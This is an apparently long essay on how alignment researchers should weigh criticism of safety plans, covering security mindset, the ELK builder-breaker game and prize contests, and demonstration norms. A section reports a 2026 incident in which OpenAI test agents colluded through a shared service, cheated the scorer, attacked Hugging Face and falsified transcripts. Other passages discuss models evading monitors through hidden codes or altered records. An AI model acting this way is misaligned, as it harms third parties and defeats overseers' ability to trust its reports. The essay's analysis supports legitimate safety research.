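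Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, goes further. Amber has invested in a project that raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. She worries that somebody will trick the drones into handing over money. Mr Topaz, who runs the project, says of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. Coral has never met Topaz, but she concludes that he lacks even ordinary paranoia and that his scepticism makes his case worse than hopeless. She puts the odds against a secure product at a million to one, and says tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to one.

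Coral has good grounds for some of this, since anyone who reads Topaz's answer can see that it describes what he wants the drones to do and ignores the thief. But Coral also tells Amber that many people, possibly including her, will be unable to think in the deeper way even after an explanation. When Amber asks Coral how she knows that she herself is one of the few who can, Coral encourages underconfident readers to try but never answers the question.

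Disagreeing with a critic can be evidence that a researcher lacks security mindset, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the critic is right. Suppose a critic tells 100 researchers that their plans are flawed, and 40 of them cannot see flaws in their own work (all figures here are invented). Of those 40, 36 disagree with the critic. If the critic is often wrong, many of the other 60 will disagree too, say 42. A researcher who disagrees then has a 46% chance of lacking the skill (36 out of 78), only slightly more than the 40% at the start. If the critic is nearly always right, perhaps only nine of the other 60 disagree, and the chance rises to 80% (36 out of 45). So the critic can infer a defect from disagreement only by assuming that his objections are usually sound, but the dispute is about whether this one is.

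One commenter on the second dialogue turned the charge on Yudkowsky himself. If security mindset is innate, the commenter argued, Yudkowsky can't have it, because he founded his institute to build AI without regard for safety and saw the danger only later. The commenter meant this as a reductio ad absurdum, and it works. It shows how easily anyone who has made a mistake can be accused of lacking security mindset. The commenter also asked whether Coral could really make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. Someone else, in a reply defending much of the dialogue, agreed that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the skill is often untrainable.

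Another commenter had seen someone learn security mindset. A medical equipment company made one of its software managers head of security, and after some years of training courses and hacker conferences, he could tell good security consultants from bad ones. This is only one anecdote, but a critic who says an opponent will never understand needs some answer to it.

Yudkowsky has also made the charge against nearly his whole field. He wrote that other AI safety researchers seemed less able to think adversarially than "savvier science fiction authors", because he had not seen them work out how an AI would behave if people could read its thoughts. A commenter thought he had mistaken disagreement for inability, because most researchers did not share his belief that methods of keeping an AI correctable would suddenly and invisibly fail as it grew more intelligent. The commenter argued that if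 they assumed this, they would predict much the same disaster as he did.

Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would be a good way to check the charge. The critic states the premise and asks the opponent to suppose that it is true and then attack the plan. An opponent who can describe the attack has the skill and disputes the premise. One who produces only feeble worries, such as that the code might be too strong for its owner to recover a lost password, has given the critic some evidence. (Coral says that inventors of hopeless codes really do give answers like that.)

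### Shah's objection and Vaniver's reply

In late 2021, MIRI began publishing conversations between Yudkowsky and several other researchers. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, LessWrong's general discussion of the completed series, a member called Vaniver worried that people were still "rolling their own crypto", a security professional's term for amateurs inventing their own encryption. Vaniver thought people kept asking Yudkowsky to find the hole in each new alignment proposal but weren't learning that the next one would probably have a hole too, so nobody would be able to replace him if he stopped.

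Rohin Shah objected that this made other researchers sound as if they left the search for flaws to Yudkowsky, agreed with whatever he found, and learned nothing from it. Shah said he did try to break his own proposals. He disagreed with Yudkowsky's diagnoses and usually didn't ask for them because he didn't expect them to help. He thought the same was true of others, such as Christiano and Ngo.

Vaniver apologised for the muddled framing and withdrew the suggestion that people should ask Yudkowsky or agree with him. But Vaniver still thought that Yudkowsky was right about many specific problems and that security mindset was the right attitude to alignment. Vaniver also thought the worry was worth investigating even if it was fairly unlikely to be true, because ignoring it would be so harmful if it was. Vaniver later added that the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge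 seemed a great example of people breaking their own proposals.

Shah's answer shows that someone can look for flaws and still reject another person's account of them, a possibility the original charge left out. It doesn't show that his proposals are sound or that Yudkowsky's diagnoses are wrong, and outsiders have only his word for what he does in private. Researchers who publish their failed proposals, along with the attacks that broke them, give outsiders better evidence.

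Elsewhere in the discussion, Vaniver had mixed feelings about Yudkowsky's habit of matching what people say to a familiar pattern and then answering the thinking he associates with that pattern, which isn't always what the person is thinking. Another member, Raemon, said that somebody used to tell him that he was biased and that his stated reasons were rationalisations. He protested because his reasons seemed good to him, but eventually decided that they had both been right, since he had the bias and was also reasoning properly. On that account, a person's argument may be sound even if the diagnosis of the person is correct.

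Shah and Vaniver also found a version of the disagreement they could examine. Yudkowsky had said that a consistent story about how an AI works will always be less hopeful than a forecast that freely combines attractive features. In Vaniver's example, half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent will conclude that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Similarly, a plan might need an AI to have two properties that exclude each other, and someone who considers them separately won't notice.

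Shah replied that the error can go the other way. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four. Multiplying gives an eighth for numbers that are both, but the true share is a quarter, because every number divisible by four is even. His practical example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. People had listed everything it would need, including long-term planning, teamwork and coping with hidden information, and thought one algorithm was very unlikely to manage it all, but a fairly standard one was enough. Vaniver's example was lab-grown meat, where some projections seemed to need tanks that were both much larger and much smaller.

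A critic can name two requirements of the plan that conflict, rather than say "you're being naively optimistic." Someone who knows the plan can then check whether the requirements do conflict, regardless of whether they or the critic is more paranoid.

### Whether the training process is an adversary

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that lessons from computer security don't carry over well to training AI. Security professionals face intelligent opponents who look for flaws, but researchers training an AI usually don't, because the mathematical laws that govern training don't "think back". Pope agreed that a misaligned AI, once built, would be an adversary. But he thought the real task was to build an AI that doesn't game its instructions in the first place, and that researchers had made enormous progress on this. He cited evidence that as language models learn from more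 text, they rely less on shortcuts in a small set of examples and more on linguistic rules.

A commenter accepted that training has no malice, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. If a program can score well by cheating, the search may find it. Whether the result is an adversary depends on what the developers rewarded and which examples they used. The commenter thought most choices would produce a misaligned system, so developers need security mindset when they make those choices, before any adversary exists. When Pope remarked that security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values, the commenter offered childproofing as a counterexample.

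The two of them agreed that training is neutral and that a misaligned system would be dangerous. They disagreed about how often ordinary training choices lead to such a system, and deciding whether alignment resembles computer security can't settle that. Another commenter thought that people often put the argument backwards. The reasons for expecting a strong search to exploit badly specified goals justify security mindset in alignment, so a critic who appeals to the mindset still has to give those reasons.

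### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

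OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service that, as METR understands it, nobody had explicitly designed to keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents, including many with impossible tasks, used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

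Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had a universal way to cheat on the test. They expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer, so they spent the following days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheat. They attacked another company for clues about how to defeat this check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

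In one respect, the incident strongly supports the commenter against Pope. These systems searched for weaknesses in their surroundings, and a shared service that was harmless in ordinary use became dangerous once hundreds of agents were looking for a way to cheat. Soares's program with a dozen small vulnerabilities no longer seems far-fetched. Pope says security mindset is appropriate once such a system exists, and developers now have to design their tests on the assumption that one might exist.

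The incident is weaker evidence about Pope's main claim, which concerned training. The attack took place during a test of models that OpenAI had already trained, and METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR still wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. If OpenAI had been rewarding cheating by mistake, Pope could say that better rewards would have prevented the attack, and the commenter could say that developers need security mindset when choosing rewards. The incident does count against any suggestion that developers had already solved the problem of systems gaming their instructions.

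The evidence on particular alignment plans is mixed. In the plan from the seminar, for example, a second model reads the written reasoning of the first. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale, so a plan that trusts an agent's record of its own actions has a known weakness. But the investigators learned much of what they know by reading the agents' reasoning. It showed that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while one called the scheme malicious and refused to take part. The written reasoning was therefore informative, at least for these models, and somebody reading it at the time might have stopped the agents.

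The agents were taking a hacking test, which rewards breaking into things, and many of them had no honest way to pass, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents would behave like this in office work. The investigators also spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, though they describe those systems as often unreliable. The report doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm people, or how a plan would work on a system much more capable than they were.

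People can accept all these findings and still disagree about the future. The incident was serious and the public learned about it, so it fits the hope that AI systems will fail in survivable ways before they fail in fatal ones. But Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Anyone told that the attack "proved the pessimists right" should ask which pessimist was right and which plan they were right about.

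### Ask for the attacker, the step and the consequence

Suppose a critic tells a researcher that her monitoring plan shows no security mindset. She could defend her record or point out that the critic has made mistakes too, but either answer keeps the conversation on people instead of the plan. A better answer is to accept, for the sake of argument, that she lacks the skill, and ask the critic who or what would attack the plan, which step it would attack, and what would happen then.

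| What the critic says | Attacker | Step attacked | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A clever enough system will get round this." | The monitored model | Not stated | Not stated |
| "The model could alter its record before the monitor reads it." | The monitored model | The monitor receives an accurate record | The monitor approves an action that it should have stopped |
| "Training on the monitor's verdicts will favour models that hide their reasons." | The training process, without any intent | The written reasoning shows why the model acts | The monitor sees honest-looking reasons for dishonest acts |

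The attacker doesn't need to be a person or have bad intentions, as the last row shows. Anything that selects strongly enough for the bad outcome can play that role, as in Coral's point about search. If the critic can't name anything that would push the system towards the failure, the flaw may still matter because it could cause the failure by accident, and the researcher can ask how often such accidents happen.

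A critic may object that a list of attacks misses the point because the deeper skill is removing assumptions. That is reasonable, and the researcher can then ask which assumption the critic would remove and what he would replace it with. Coral's advice helps here, although she doubts it will work. The designer writes down, in neutral language, the whole argument for why the system is safe, including every factual assumption, and then asks whether she believes each one. "The monitor works" only restates what the designer hopes for. "The record contains every command that the model ran" is a claim about the world, and METR's transcripts are evidence about whether it is safe to assume.

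Once the critic has made a definite claim, the group should judge only that claim. In the second row of the table, somebody needs to check whether the model can change its record. If it can, the plan has a flaw, even if the critic was rude and has been wrong about every previous plan. If the record is on a machine that the model cannot reach, this attack fails, however famous the critic is. He may then propose a different attack, perhaps on the machine itself, and the group should judge that claim separately. It should not treat the first failure as proof that he has nothing to say, or the second attempt as proof that the plan is doomed. Whether he should also have to demonstrate the attack depends on how much work a demonstration would take.

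Sometimes the critic can't say which step of the plan would fail. His unease may still count as some evidence if he has often been right about similar systems, and a few general questions may help him explain it. The researcher can also try to break the plan herself and write down each attack, including the ones she couldn't answer. The critic can then look for attacks she missed, and the result would be better evidence about her security mindset than his first remark was.

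## How to give credit for finding flaws in a plan

A critic who finds a real flaw early can save a team months of work, so it makes sense to admire people who find flaws in plans. Designers often miss the flaws in their own work, and most alignment plans seem to have some. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, offered prizes for solutions to one alignment problem and received 197 proposals. It sorted about 90% of them into families and explained how it thought each family could fail.

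A community that wants better plans should give critics credit for identifying flaws, not just for predicting failure. When nearly every plan has a flaw, a critic can predict failure correctly without understanding any of the plans. Suppose that 95 of 100 plans have a fatal flaw (all figures here are invented). One critic says that every plan will fail, and is wrong five times. A second critic objects to 30 plans, names the step that fails in each, and is wrong six times. A simple count of errors slightly favours the first critic. But he would say the same about a sound plan as a flawed one, so his verdicts have a likelihood ratio of one and don't help anyone tell the two apart. The second critic has shown the designers of 24 plans what to repair.

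Finding a flaw takes much more work than suggesting one. A listener needs a minute to think of a plausible way for a monitoring plan to fail, but the designer may need days to find out whether it would actually fail that way. If five colleagues each raise one such worry a week, and each worry takes her two days to investigate, she has ten days of checking to do in each five-day week. Any of the worries could be right, and a one-minute remark could save her a year of work, so someone has to check them. Who does so depends largely on the rules for giving credit.

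### The demonstration norm in computer security

In computer security, the critic does most of the work of showing that a flaw is real. However convincingly hackers argue that a product has a flaw, they get no status from the community until they have made something fail, preferably a product in use but at least a toy program. LessWrong member lc recommended this rule to alignment researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). "POC || GTFO" is a crude way of saying "proof of concept or get out."

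The rule exists because outsiders easily imagine attacks that would not work. According to lc, newcomers to security are often shocked by how many of their attacks almost succeed. The attacks fail because the engineers on the other side have thought about attackers too, and small, little-known technical choices defeat most of them. A story about an attack can therefore convince an ordinary, security-aware programmer and still be false. lc compares people who worry about such attacks to chess players who can't analyse a complicated position, so they see threats that aren't there, defend the wrong squares and lose. Security researchers also have a financial interest in alarming people, and listeners tend to forget warnings that came to nothing, so bleak claims get more credit than they deserve.

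lc illustrates the rule with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. Someone who has heard a little about security at a party tells the developer of a network service that the service's programming language makes a certain kind of mistake dangerous. The developer asks what an attack would look like. The partygoer improvises one, the developer improvises a defence, and both are satisfied. In practice the attack they discussed would normally be impossible, so they have defended against something that doesn't exist. Years later a real attack takes down most of the internet.

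In the second version, the developer refuses to discuss the worry without a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, finds that the original idea was mistaken, and comes back with a working attack on a small sample program. The problem turns out to be worse than the partygoer had thought. They can now check whether a given defence would have stopped this attack or a variation on it.

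The internet still goes down in the second version, because somebody finds a way round the new defence. lc says that both characters lack security mindset, and that the lasting fix would have been to change the language or its tools to make the mistake impossible. The demonstration taught them how one failure works, but didn't lead them to the assumption they should have removed. lc wrote the story to make a case, so it isn't evidence of how often demonstrations improve a defence. It does explain why a demonstration is useful even to someone who already believes the objection, because the partygoer was right that the service was vulnerable, but this helped nobody without the eight weeks of work.

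### When nobody can safely demonstrate the failure

Critics can't always demonstrate a flaw, because some of the failures that alignment researchers fear most involve systems that don't exist, and nobody should build one to prove a point. A later reviewer of lc's post didn't even want a proof of concept of a misaligned superintelligence. The reviewer still thought the field had benefited from two years of growing emphasis on experiments and demonstrations, and suggested a softer rule, "POC || admit you're unsure". Critics could then make an argument without a demonstration, as long as they said how uncertain it was.

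Security professionals don't follow the strict rule everywhere either. In a debate about it, LessWrong members pointed out that Firefox's developers treat certain crashes as security flaws without waiting for an exploit. One reply was that people have turned such crashes into attacks tens of thousands of times, so another demonstration would add little. Alignment researchers have no such history. Cryptographers were also holding conferences by 2006 on codes that could withstand quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15. They already knew from the mathematics what a larger machine could do. A community that gave no credit before a full demonstration would have started that work much later.

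One participant distinguished two conversations that people tend to confuse. In the first, a critic says that a program has a particular flaw, and it is fair to ask him to show it. In the second, a developer claims to be 99.99999% sure that a program has no serious flaws, and a critic answers that such confidence is unreasonable. The second critic doesn't need to demonstrate a flaw, because the long history of flaws in supposedly secure software is enough evidence. But he deserves less credit than a critic who finds one, since he has given a good reason to lower a very high estimate without helping anyone find a flaw.

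A demonstration can also earn too much credit. Some researchers have trained small systems that learned a different goal from the one their designers intended. One critic thought these demonstrations did little to support the forecasts they were supposed to illustrate, because the systems behaved much the same in training and afterwards, while the feared system behaves well in training and very differently later. If that description is right, the demonstrations show that a system can learn the wrong goal, but anyone who wants credit for the more frightening claim needs more evidence.

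The softer rule keeps true objections that the strict rule would lose, but it relies on critics to judge their own uncertainty. It could also lead them to understate a good argument. The cryptographers had a proof about what a quantum computer could do and had no reason to express doubt about it, though they had reason to be unsure when anyone would build one.

### The builder and the breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a procedure in which critics provide something between a demonstration and a bare argument. It applies the procedure to the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice failed to solve, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check.

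Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. One part of an AI system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system carries out actions whose forecast looks good to people. But swapping the diamond for a fake, or feeding the camera a false picture, also produces a forecast that looks good. The predictor can forecast the false picture correctly only if its computation contains information about the tampering. The designers want to train an extra part, the reporter, to use that information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

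Two players then take turns. The first round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. It will practise on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and will hopefully give true answers in hard cases too.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which this could fail, including how the predictor computes its forecasts and how people reason about the vault.
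3. The builder says what the reporter should learn in that world, which is to translate the predictor's information into terms people use.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that would do equally well in training. It works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that. In the easy cases this is always the truth, so training can't tell the two reporters apart. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the bad reporter says the diamond is safe.
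5. The builder can ask for more details and argue that the breaker's world is implausible or contradicts itself. If that works, the breaker needs a new counterexample. Otherwise the builder needs a new plan.

In the next round, the builder lets one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. The operator knows what happened and can supply correct answers to questions an observer would get wrong, so training now penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer. The breaker then proposes a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. This reporter passes the new training but still misses tricks that depend on physics no human understands.

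Christiano and colleagues accept a breaker's case as a counterexample only if the system can understand the question, its answer is clearly wrong, and it already has the information that would correct the answer. Both players may leave out details to save time, as mathematicians do in an informal proof, but they must be able to supply them on request. If the players can't make a vague counterexample precise, they should suspect that it was never sound. At the second step, the seminar listener who said that a plan wouldn't survive contact with real intelligence would have had to describe a world in which the plan fails.

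In this game, a counterexample breaks the plan if the predictor could work the way the breaker describes, however unlikely that is. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that a method suited to today's systems could stop working soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. The standard also lets theorists propose and reject ideas every day. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, who also worked on the report, worries that theorists can otherwise easily spend years on work that only looks like progress, because they can't tell whether an insight matters.

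One reader found this strange and would have preferred to rank proposals by how likely they were to work. A grant panel also cares about that likelihood. A breaker who wins has shown that nobody can guarantee the plan will work, but its chance of failure could still be 5% or 95%. A panel that treats the win as a forecast therefore gives the objection too much credit.

### What the prizes paid for

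In Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), the two researchers opened the game to the public. They offered $5,000 for any plan that survived all the counterexamples published so far. A plan they hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. They also offered sums in between for entries that came with new counterexamples, so someone could be paid for proposing a broad approach and showing why no version of it would work. Once they published a counterexample in the comments, later entries had to deal with it too.

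According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight of them received $70,000 in total. Over the whole contest, the center awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but nobody won $50,000.

The judges gave a plan more credit if they had to assume more to break it. Many people suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are the most helpful. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides a code for the second AI in its choice of words, so its answers are useful without being true. The judges thought such a code would nearly always be possible, and they gave these entries only an honourable mention. Other entrants anticipated this and restricted the reporter to a few possible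 answers, which had to be consistent with one another. To break these plans, the judges had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts the camera doesn't settle, for example by making up events on the far side of the Moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, and these entries won prizes.

The judges were in effect measuring how much a critic has to assume before a plan fails. A seminar organiser can use the same measure without offering money. If an objection holds in almost any circumstances, the plan's author should have dealt with it before the seminar. If it holds only when three unusual things are true at once, the plan still fails in the worst case, but its author has done well and the group can discuss how likely those things are.

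The contest's organisers acknowledged its faults. They made many fuzzy judgements, and their standards changed a little between the first and second halves. They also paid a good deal for approaches they had already thought of, because most entries explored those. This was partly intended. Karnofsky says the contest existed mostly to find people the Center might hire, and the rules list supporting people who were learning the problem as one of its main aims.

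The game also made proposing a plan take nearly as little effort as objecting to one. One person with little technical training spent 20 to 30 hours in total on proposals that would have won $15,000 if they had been eligible. A researcher who already knew the report well needed about an hour to produce a rough proposal and a counterexample to it. When a plan takes an hour to write, its author loses little if somebody shows that it fails, and the critic has no great advantage. This only holds while the plan is a sketch, because a team that has spent a year building a monitoring system will be less willing to give it up.

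### One objection to many plans

Nate Soares of MIRI used a very different method in July 2022. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he asked how each of about ten approaches would survive what he considers the central problem, the sharp left turn. He expects an AI system's abilities to improve suddenly across many fields at some point, while the training that made it behave well fails to carry over. He argued that nearly all the approaches avoided this problem, mostly by assuming it away or trying to get around it, though he was kinder to a few, including Wentworth's theoretical work.

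He had two objections to the work on eliciting latent knowledge. The system's new abilities might not come from the training process that the designers control, just as most modern human abilities come from culture rather than genes. Its concepts might also change so quickly that the reporter could no longer translate them.

Christiano replied that this was too vague to help. He and his colleagues wrote down specific ways a system's abilities might extend far beyond its training, such as long chains of logical deduction or continued learning by trial and error after release, and then looked for ways their methods could fail in each case. They had found real problems but nothing that ruined the approach. He wanted Soares to describe a computation for which the reporter would fail, or to argue more precisely that the unknown cases would be so much worse than any they could describe.

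Wentworth objected that describing the problem concretely might itself be the hard part, in which case a method that only deals with failures people can already describe would never address it. He compared Christiano to someone who claims not to know whether an updated covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial is over. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant giving examples of the difficulty and of particular approaches it defeats, not being "formal". He said it would make sense to name a pattern if researchers had watched many plans fail for similar reasons. But he thought existing plans failed in more basic ways, and that nobody had derived the sharp left turn from such a pattern. Wentworth largely accepted this.

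Other researchers said that Soares had misdescribed their work. He had written most of the survey as conversations with imaginary versions of them, and had warned that he might be getting them wrong. Stuart Armstrong, whose section did contain real quotations, replied that Soares had focused on a minor part of his method. A researcher who worked on a paper about truthful AI said that it had never claimed to solve the central problems of alignment. Rohin Shah agreed that his own plans didn't address the sharp left turn, and explained that he thought it was unlikely. Richard Ngo thought Soares's view was perhaps 20% likely to be right. One commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of paraphrases instead of quotations, while another was grateful to see anybody engage seriously with so many people's research.

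Both commenters have a point. The survey led several researchers to say publicly what they were and weren't trying to solve, and that alone made it useful. But nearly all of its verdicts depend on the same premise, that a sharp left turn is likely. A reader who concludes that ten plans have been broken has counted one objection ten times. A likely sharp left turn threatens every plan that ignores it, but most of the verdicts lose their support if it is unlikely.

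People can also earn credit for attacking an objection. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* won one of two $50,000 first prizes in an Open Philanthropy essay contest in 2023. Soares had used human evolution as an example, and Pope argued that it didn't support Soares's argument. The prize doesn't settle who is right, but it gave someone a reason to examine a famous bleak argument as closely as critics examine plans.

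### Prizes for criticism

Open Philanthropy ran that contest to test its own beliefs about AI. The other first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and a second prize of $37,500 went to one that put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default below 1%. Deceptive alignment means that a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to a forecasting tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views. Because Open Philanthropy thinks AI is dangerous, paying people to argue that the danger is smaller or further off partly corrects the field's incentive to hear only from people who share its fears.

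In 2022, effective altruists offered $100,000 for criticism of their own movement. Such a contest is harder to judge than the vault game, where judges could check whether an entry survived a published list of counterexamples. Judges of a general contest have to compare a mistake in a spreadsheet with a complaint about a whole philosophy, and they may favour whichever is better written. They also award the prizes before anyone knows whether the criticism was right or whether the organisation will act on it. An organiser could hold back part of the prize for a year and pay it to the critics whose points had led to a correction, though this would favour criticism that is easy to act on.

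Prize money doesn't guarantee entries. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* describes a contest for alignment research that received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, even though the last round paid out the most, $20,000. The page lists a lack of prestige and the organisers' time as bottlenecks. If critics mainly want respect, a forum that gives respect for grim one-liners may attract them more than the prize does.

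### Who should do the reviewing

In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016), Justin Berg tested who is good at judging new ideas. He asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how well new acts would do, and compared their forecasts with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members. People who create acts predicted the success of other creators' acts better than managers did, but they overrated their own. A laboratory experiment suggested that this is because creators practise both producing and evaluating ideas, while managers only evaluate them. The creators' advantage shrank if their own weak acts had been successful.

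This is a modest reason for an alignment seminar or grant panel to include people who have made plans, but not to let them judge their own. It is also a reason not to leave the decision to full-time critics or administrators. Christiano says he spends much of his time looking for the best arguments that his own plans will fail, which is admirable, but Berg's result suggests that he should also want someone else to look for them.

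The lesson is limited because a circus act succeeds when audiences like it, and its creators soon find out whether they do. An alignment plan can be popular with everyone and still fail, and builders get no quick feedback on plans for superhuman systems. Fellow builders may also be competing for the same grant, or share an assumption that none of them questions. A panel could address shared assumptions by including a builder from a rival approach and asking that person for a specific flaw instead of a score.

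### What each rule rewards and what it misses

| Rule | What earns credit | True objections that it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Admire anyone who dismisses a plan | Sounding certain that the plan will fail | Specific ones, which get no more attention than empty ones |
| Require a demonstration | A failure that others can watch, at least in a toy system | Those about systems that don't exist, and those from people without the time or equipment |
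| Require a demonstration or an admission of doubt | A demonstration, or an argument with its uncertainty stated | Few, though a strong argument may get too little weight |
| Builder and breaker | A consistent story in which the plan fails | Those that nobody can yet describe, and those about matters outside the game, such as a company that ignores its own tests |
| Contest for criticism | Whatever the judges find new and persuasive | Familiar ones that are still true, and ones the judges don't understand |

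A community can use several of these rules at once, because they suit different claims. If a critic says that a current model can alter its record before the monitor reads it, the group can reasonably wait for a demonstration. If the claim concerns a future system, the group can use the standard of the builder and breaker game, which requires as much as anyone can safely provide. A critic who can't meet either standard can still say so, and the group can give them some attention while saving its admiration for whoever finds the flaw.

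Research teams can also share the work of checking objections. When a junior researcher has a plausible objection but no access to the system, a grant panel could pay for a week of her time to test it, or ask the team that wrote the plan to run one experiment of her choice. Otherwise the demonstration rule mostly rewards people at organisations with large computing budgets, and the loss would be greatest for objections to those organisations' own plans.

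### Cheaper experiments

As of 2026, AI agents can write and run much of the code for a small experiment, so a demonstration that once took eight weeks may take a few days. This makes it more reasonable to ask critics to show a flaw in a current model. Designers can also test many objections to their own plans before presenting them, and have less excuse not to.

But when experiments take little effort, misleading demonstrations are also easier to produce. Suppose a flawed plan fails in half of all toy set-ups, and a sound plan fails in 2% of them because of some oddity in the set-up (the figures are invented). A critic who tries one set-up and sees a failure has strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 25 (0.5 / 0.02). A critic who has agents try 100 independent set-ups will find at least one failure 87% of the time even if the plan is sound. If the critic shows the audience only that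 failure, the likelihood ratio is about 1.15. Designers can also mislead people by showing only the set-ups in which their plan worked. Anyone who presents an automated experiment should therefore report how many set-ups they tried and what happened in all of them. With all 100 results, the audience could easily tell a sound plan, which would fail about twice, from a flawed one, which would fail about 50 times.

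Somebody also has to check that the experiment did what its author thinks it did. Agents can make mistakes or cheat, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. As experiments get easier to run, checking them will become a larger share of the work, and a community will also need to give credit to the people who do it. Easier experiments help much less with judging plans to control systems far more capable than people. They can show whether a mechanism is real in today's models, but the critic and the designer will still have to argue about whether it would work the same way in a system nobody has built.

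## How to turn a vague objection into one that can be tested

Critics often feel that a plan will fail before they have worked out how. Until they have, there is nothing for anybody to demonstrate or refute. A listener can help by asking five questions, in this order:

1. Is this what you mean? (The listener restates the objection until the critic accepts the wording.)
2. Which step of the plan fails?
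3. Under what conditions does it fail, and how badly?
4. What observation would count against the objection?
5. Does it apply to every plan, or only to this one?

In the seminar's monitoring plan, for example, a second AI model checks the first one's written reasoning. A critic says, "Optimisation will find a way round it." Optimisation here means any process, such as training, that searches for whatever scores best.

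### How much a named step is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a plan is bad (all figures here are invented). Critics say "optimisation will find a way round it" about 95 of every 100 bad plans, but also about 85 of every 100 good ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so hearing this remark raises the listener's estimate only to about 63%. Critics object to 50 of every 100 bad plans, and 5 of every 100 good ones, by naming a particular step they expect to fail. The likelihood ratio for that objection is 10, so hearing it instead raises the estimate to about 94%.

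The same figures show what happens if the listener asks for a step and gets none. Out of 100 plans, 60 are bad and 40 are good:

| What the critic does | Bad plans | Good plans | Chance that the plan is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the vague remark | 57 | 34 | 63% |
| Names a step | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| Makes the vague remark but cannot name a step | 27 | 32 | 46% |

The last row assumes that everyone who names a step started with the vague remark. If a critic looks for the faulty step and can't find one, the plan looks better than it did at the start, because critics in this example can usually find the fault when there is one. This holds only if the critic had a fair chance to look, which ten seconds in front of an audience doesn't provide.

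The 94% is also only a starting point, because the designer can check the step the critic names and find out whether the plan is one of the 2 out of 32 that are good.

### Agreeing on the wording

The listener might begin, "Do you mean that the first model will learn to write reasoning that looks honest, whatever its real reasons are?" The critic could say yes, or he could say, "Nearly, but I'm more worried that it will persuade the people who read the alarms." Either answer is good because it gives the listener a definite claim to work with. An evasive critic rejects every version and never offers his own.

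Listeners sometimes restate an objection in a way that makes the critic sound foolish, which starts a quarrel about the restatement. They should instead look for a version that the critic would be happy to defend in public.

Matthew Barnett, who thinks human extinction from AI is unlikely this century, once summarised MIRI's case on LessWrong in four steps: a powerful AI will be a single agent with long-term goals of its own; it will rapidly become able to do almost anything; its goals will have almost nothing to do with the ones its makers tried to give it; and it will therefore kill everyone. A former MIRI researcher accepted this as a quick summary, but thought it was too confident and specific, because many of the claims could be different and the outcome would still be bad. After this useful correction, Barnett could not refute the researcher by refuting one step, but he could fairly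 ask which other versions end in disaster and why.

### Finding the step that fails

"Optimisation will find a way round it" could refer to several different failures. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, show how to separate them. They examine the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call it a version of Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but they break one argument for it into premises:

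- People's attempts to specify what they value will be imperfect.
- An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
- Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and their environment.
- Restrictions on what the AI can do will, by default, fail if it is powerful enough.

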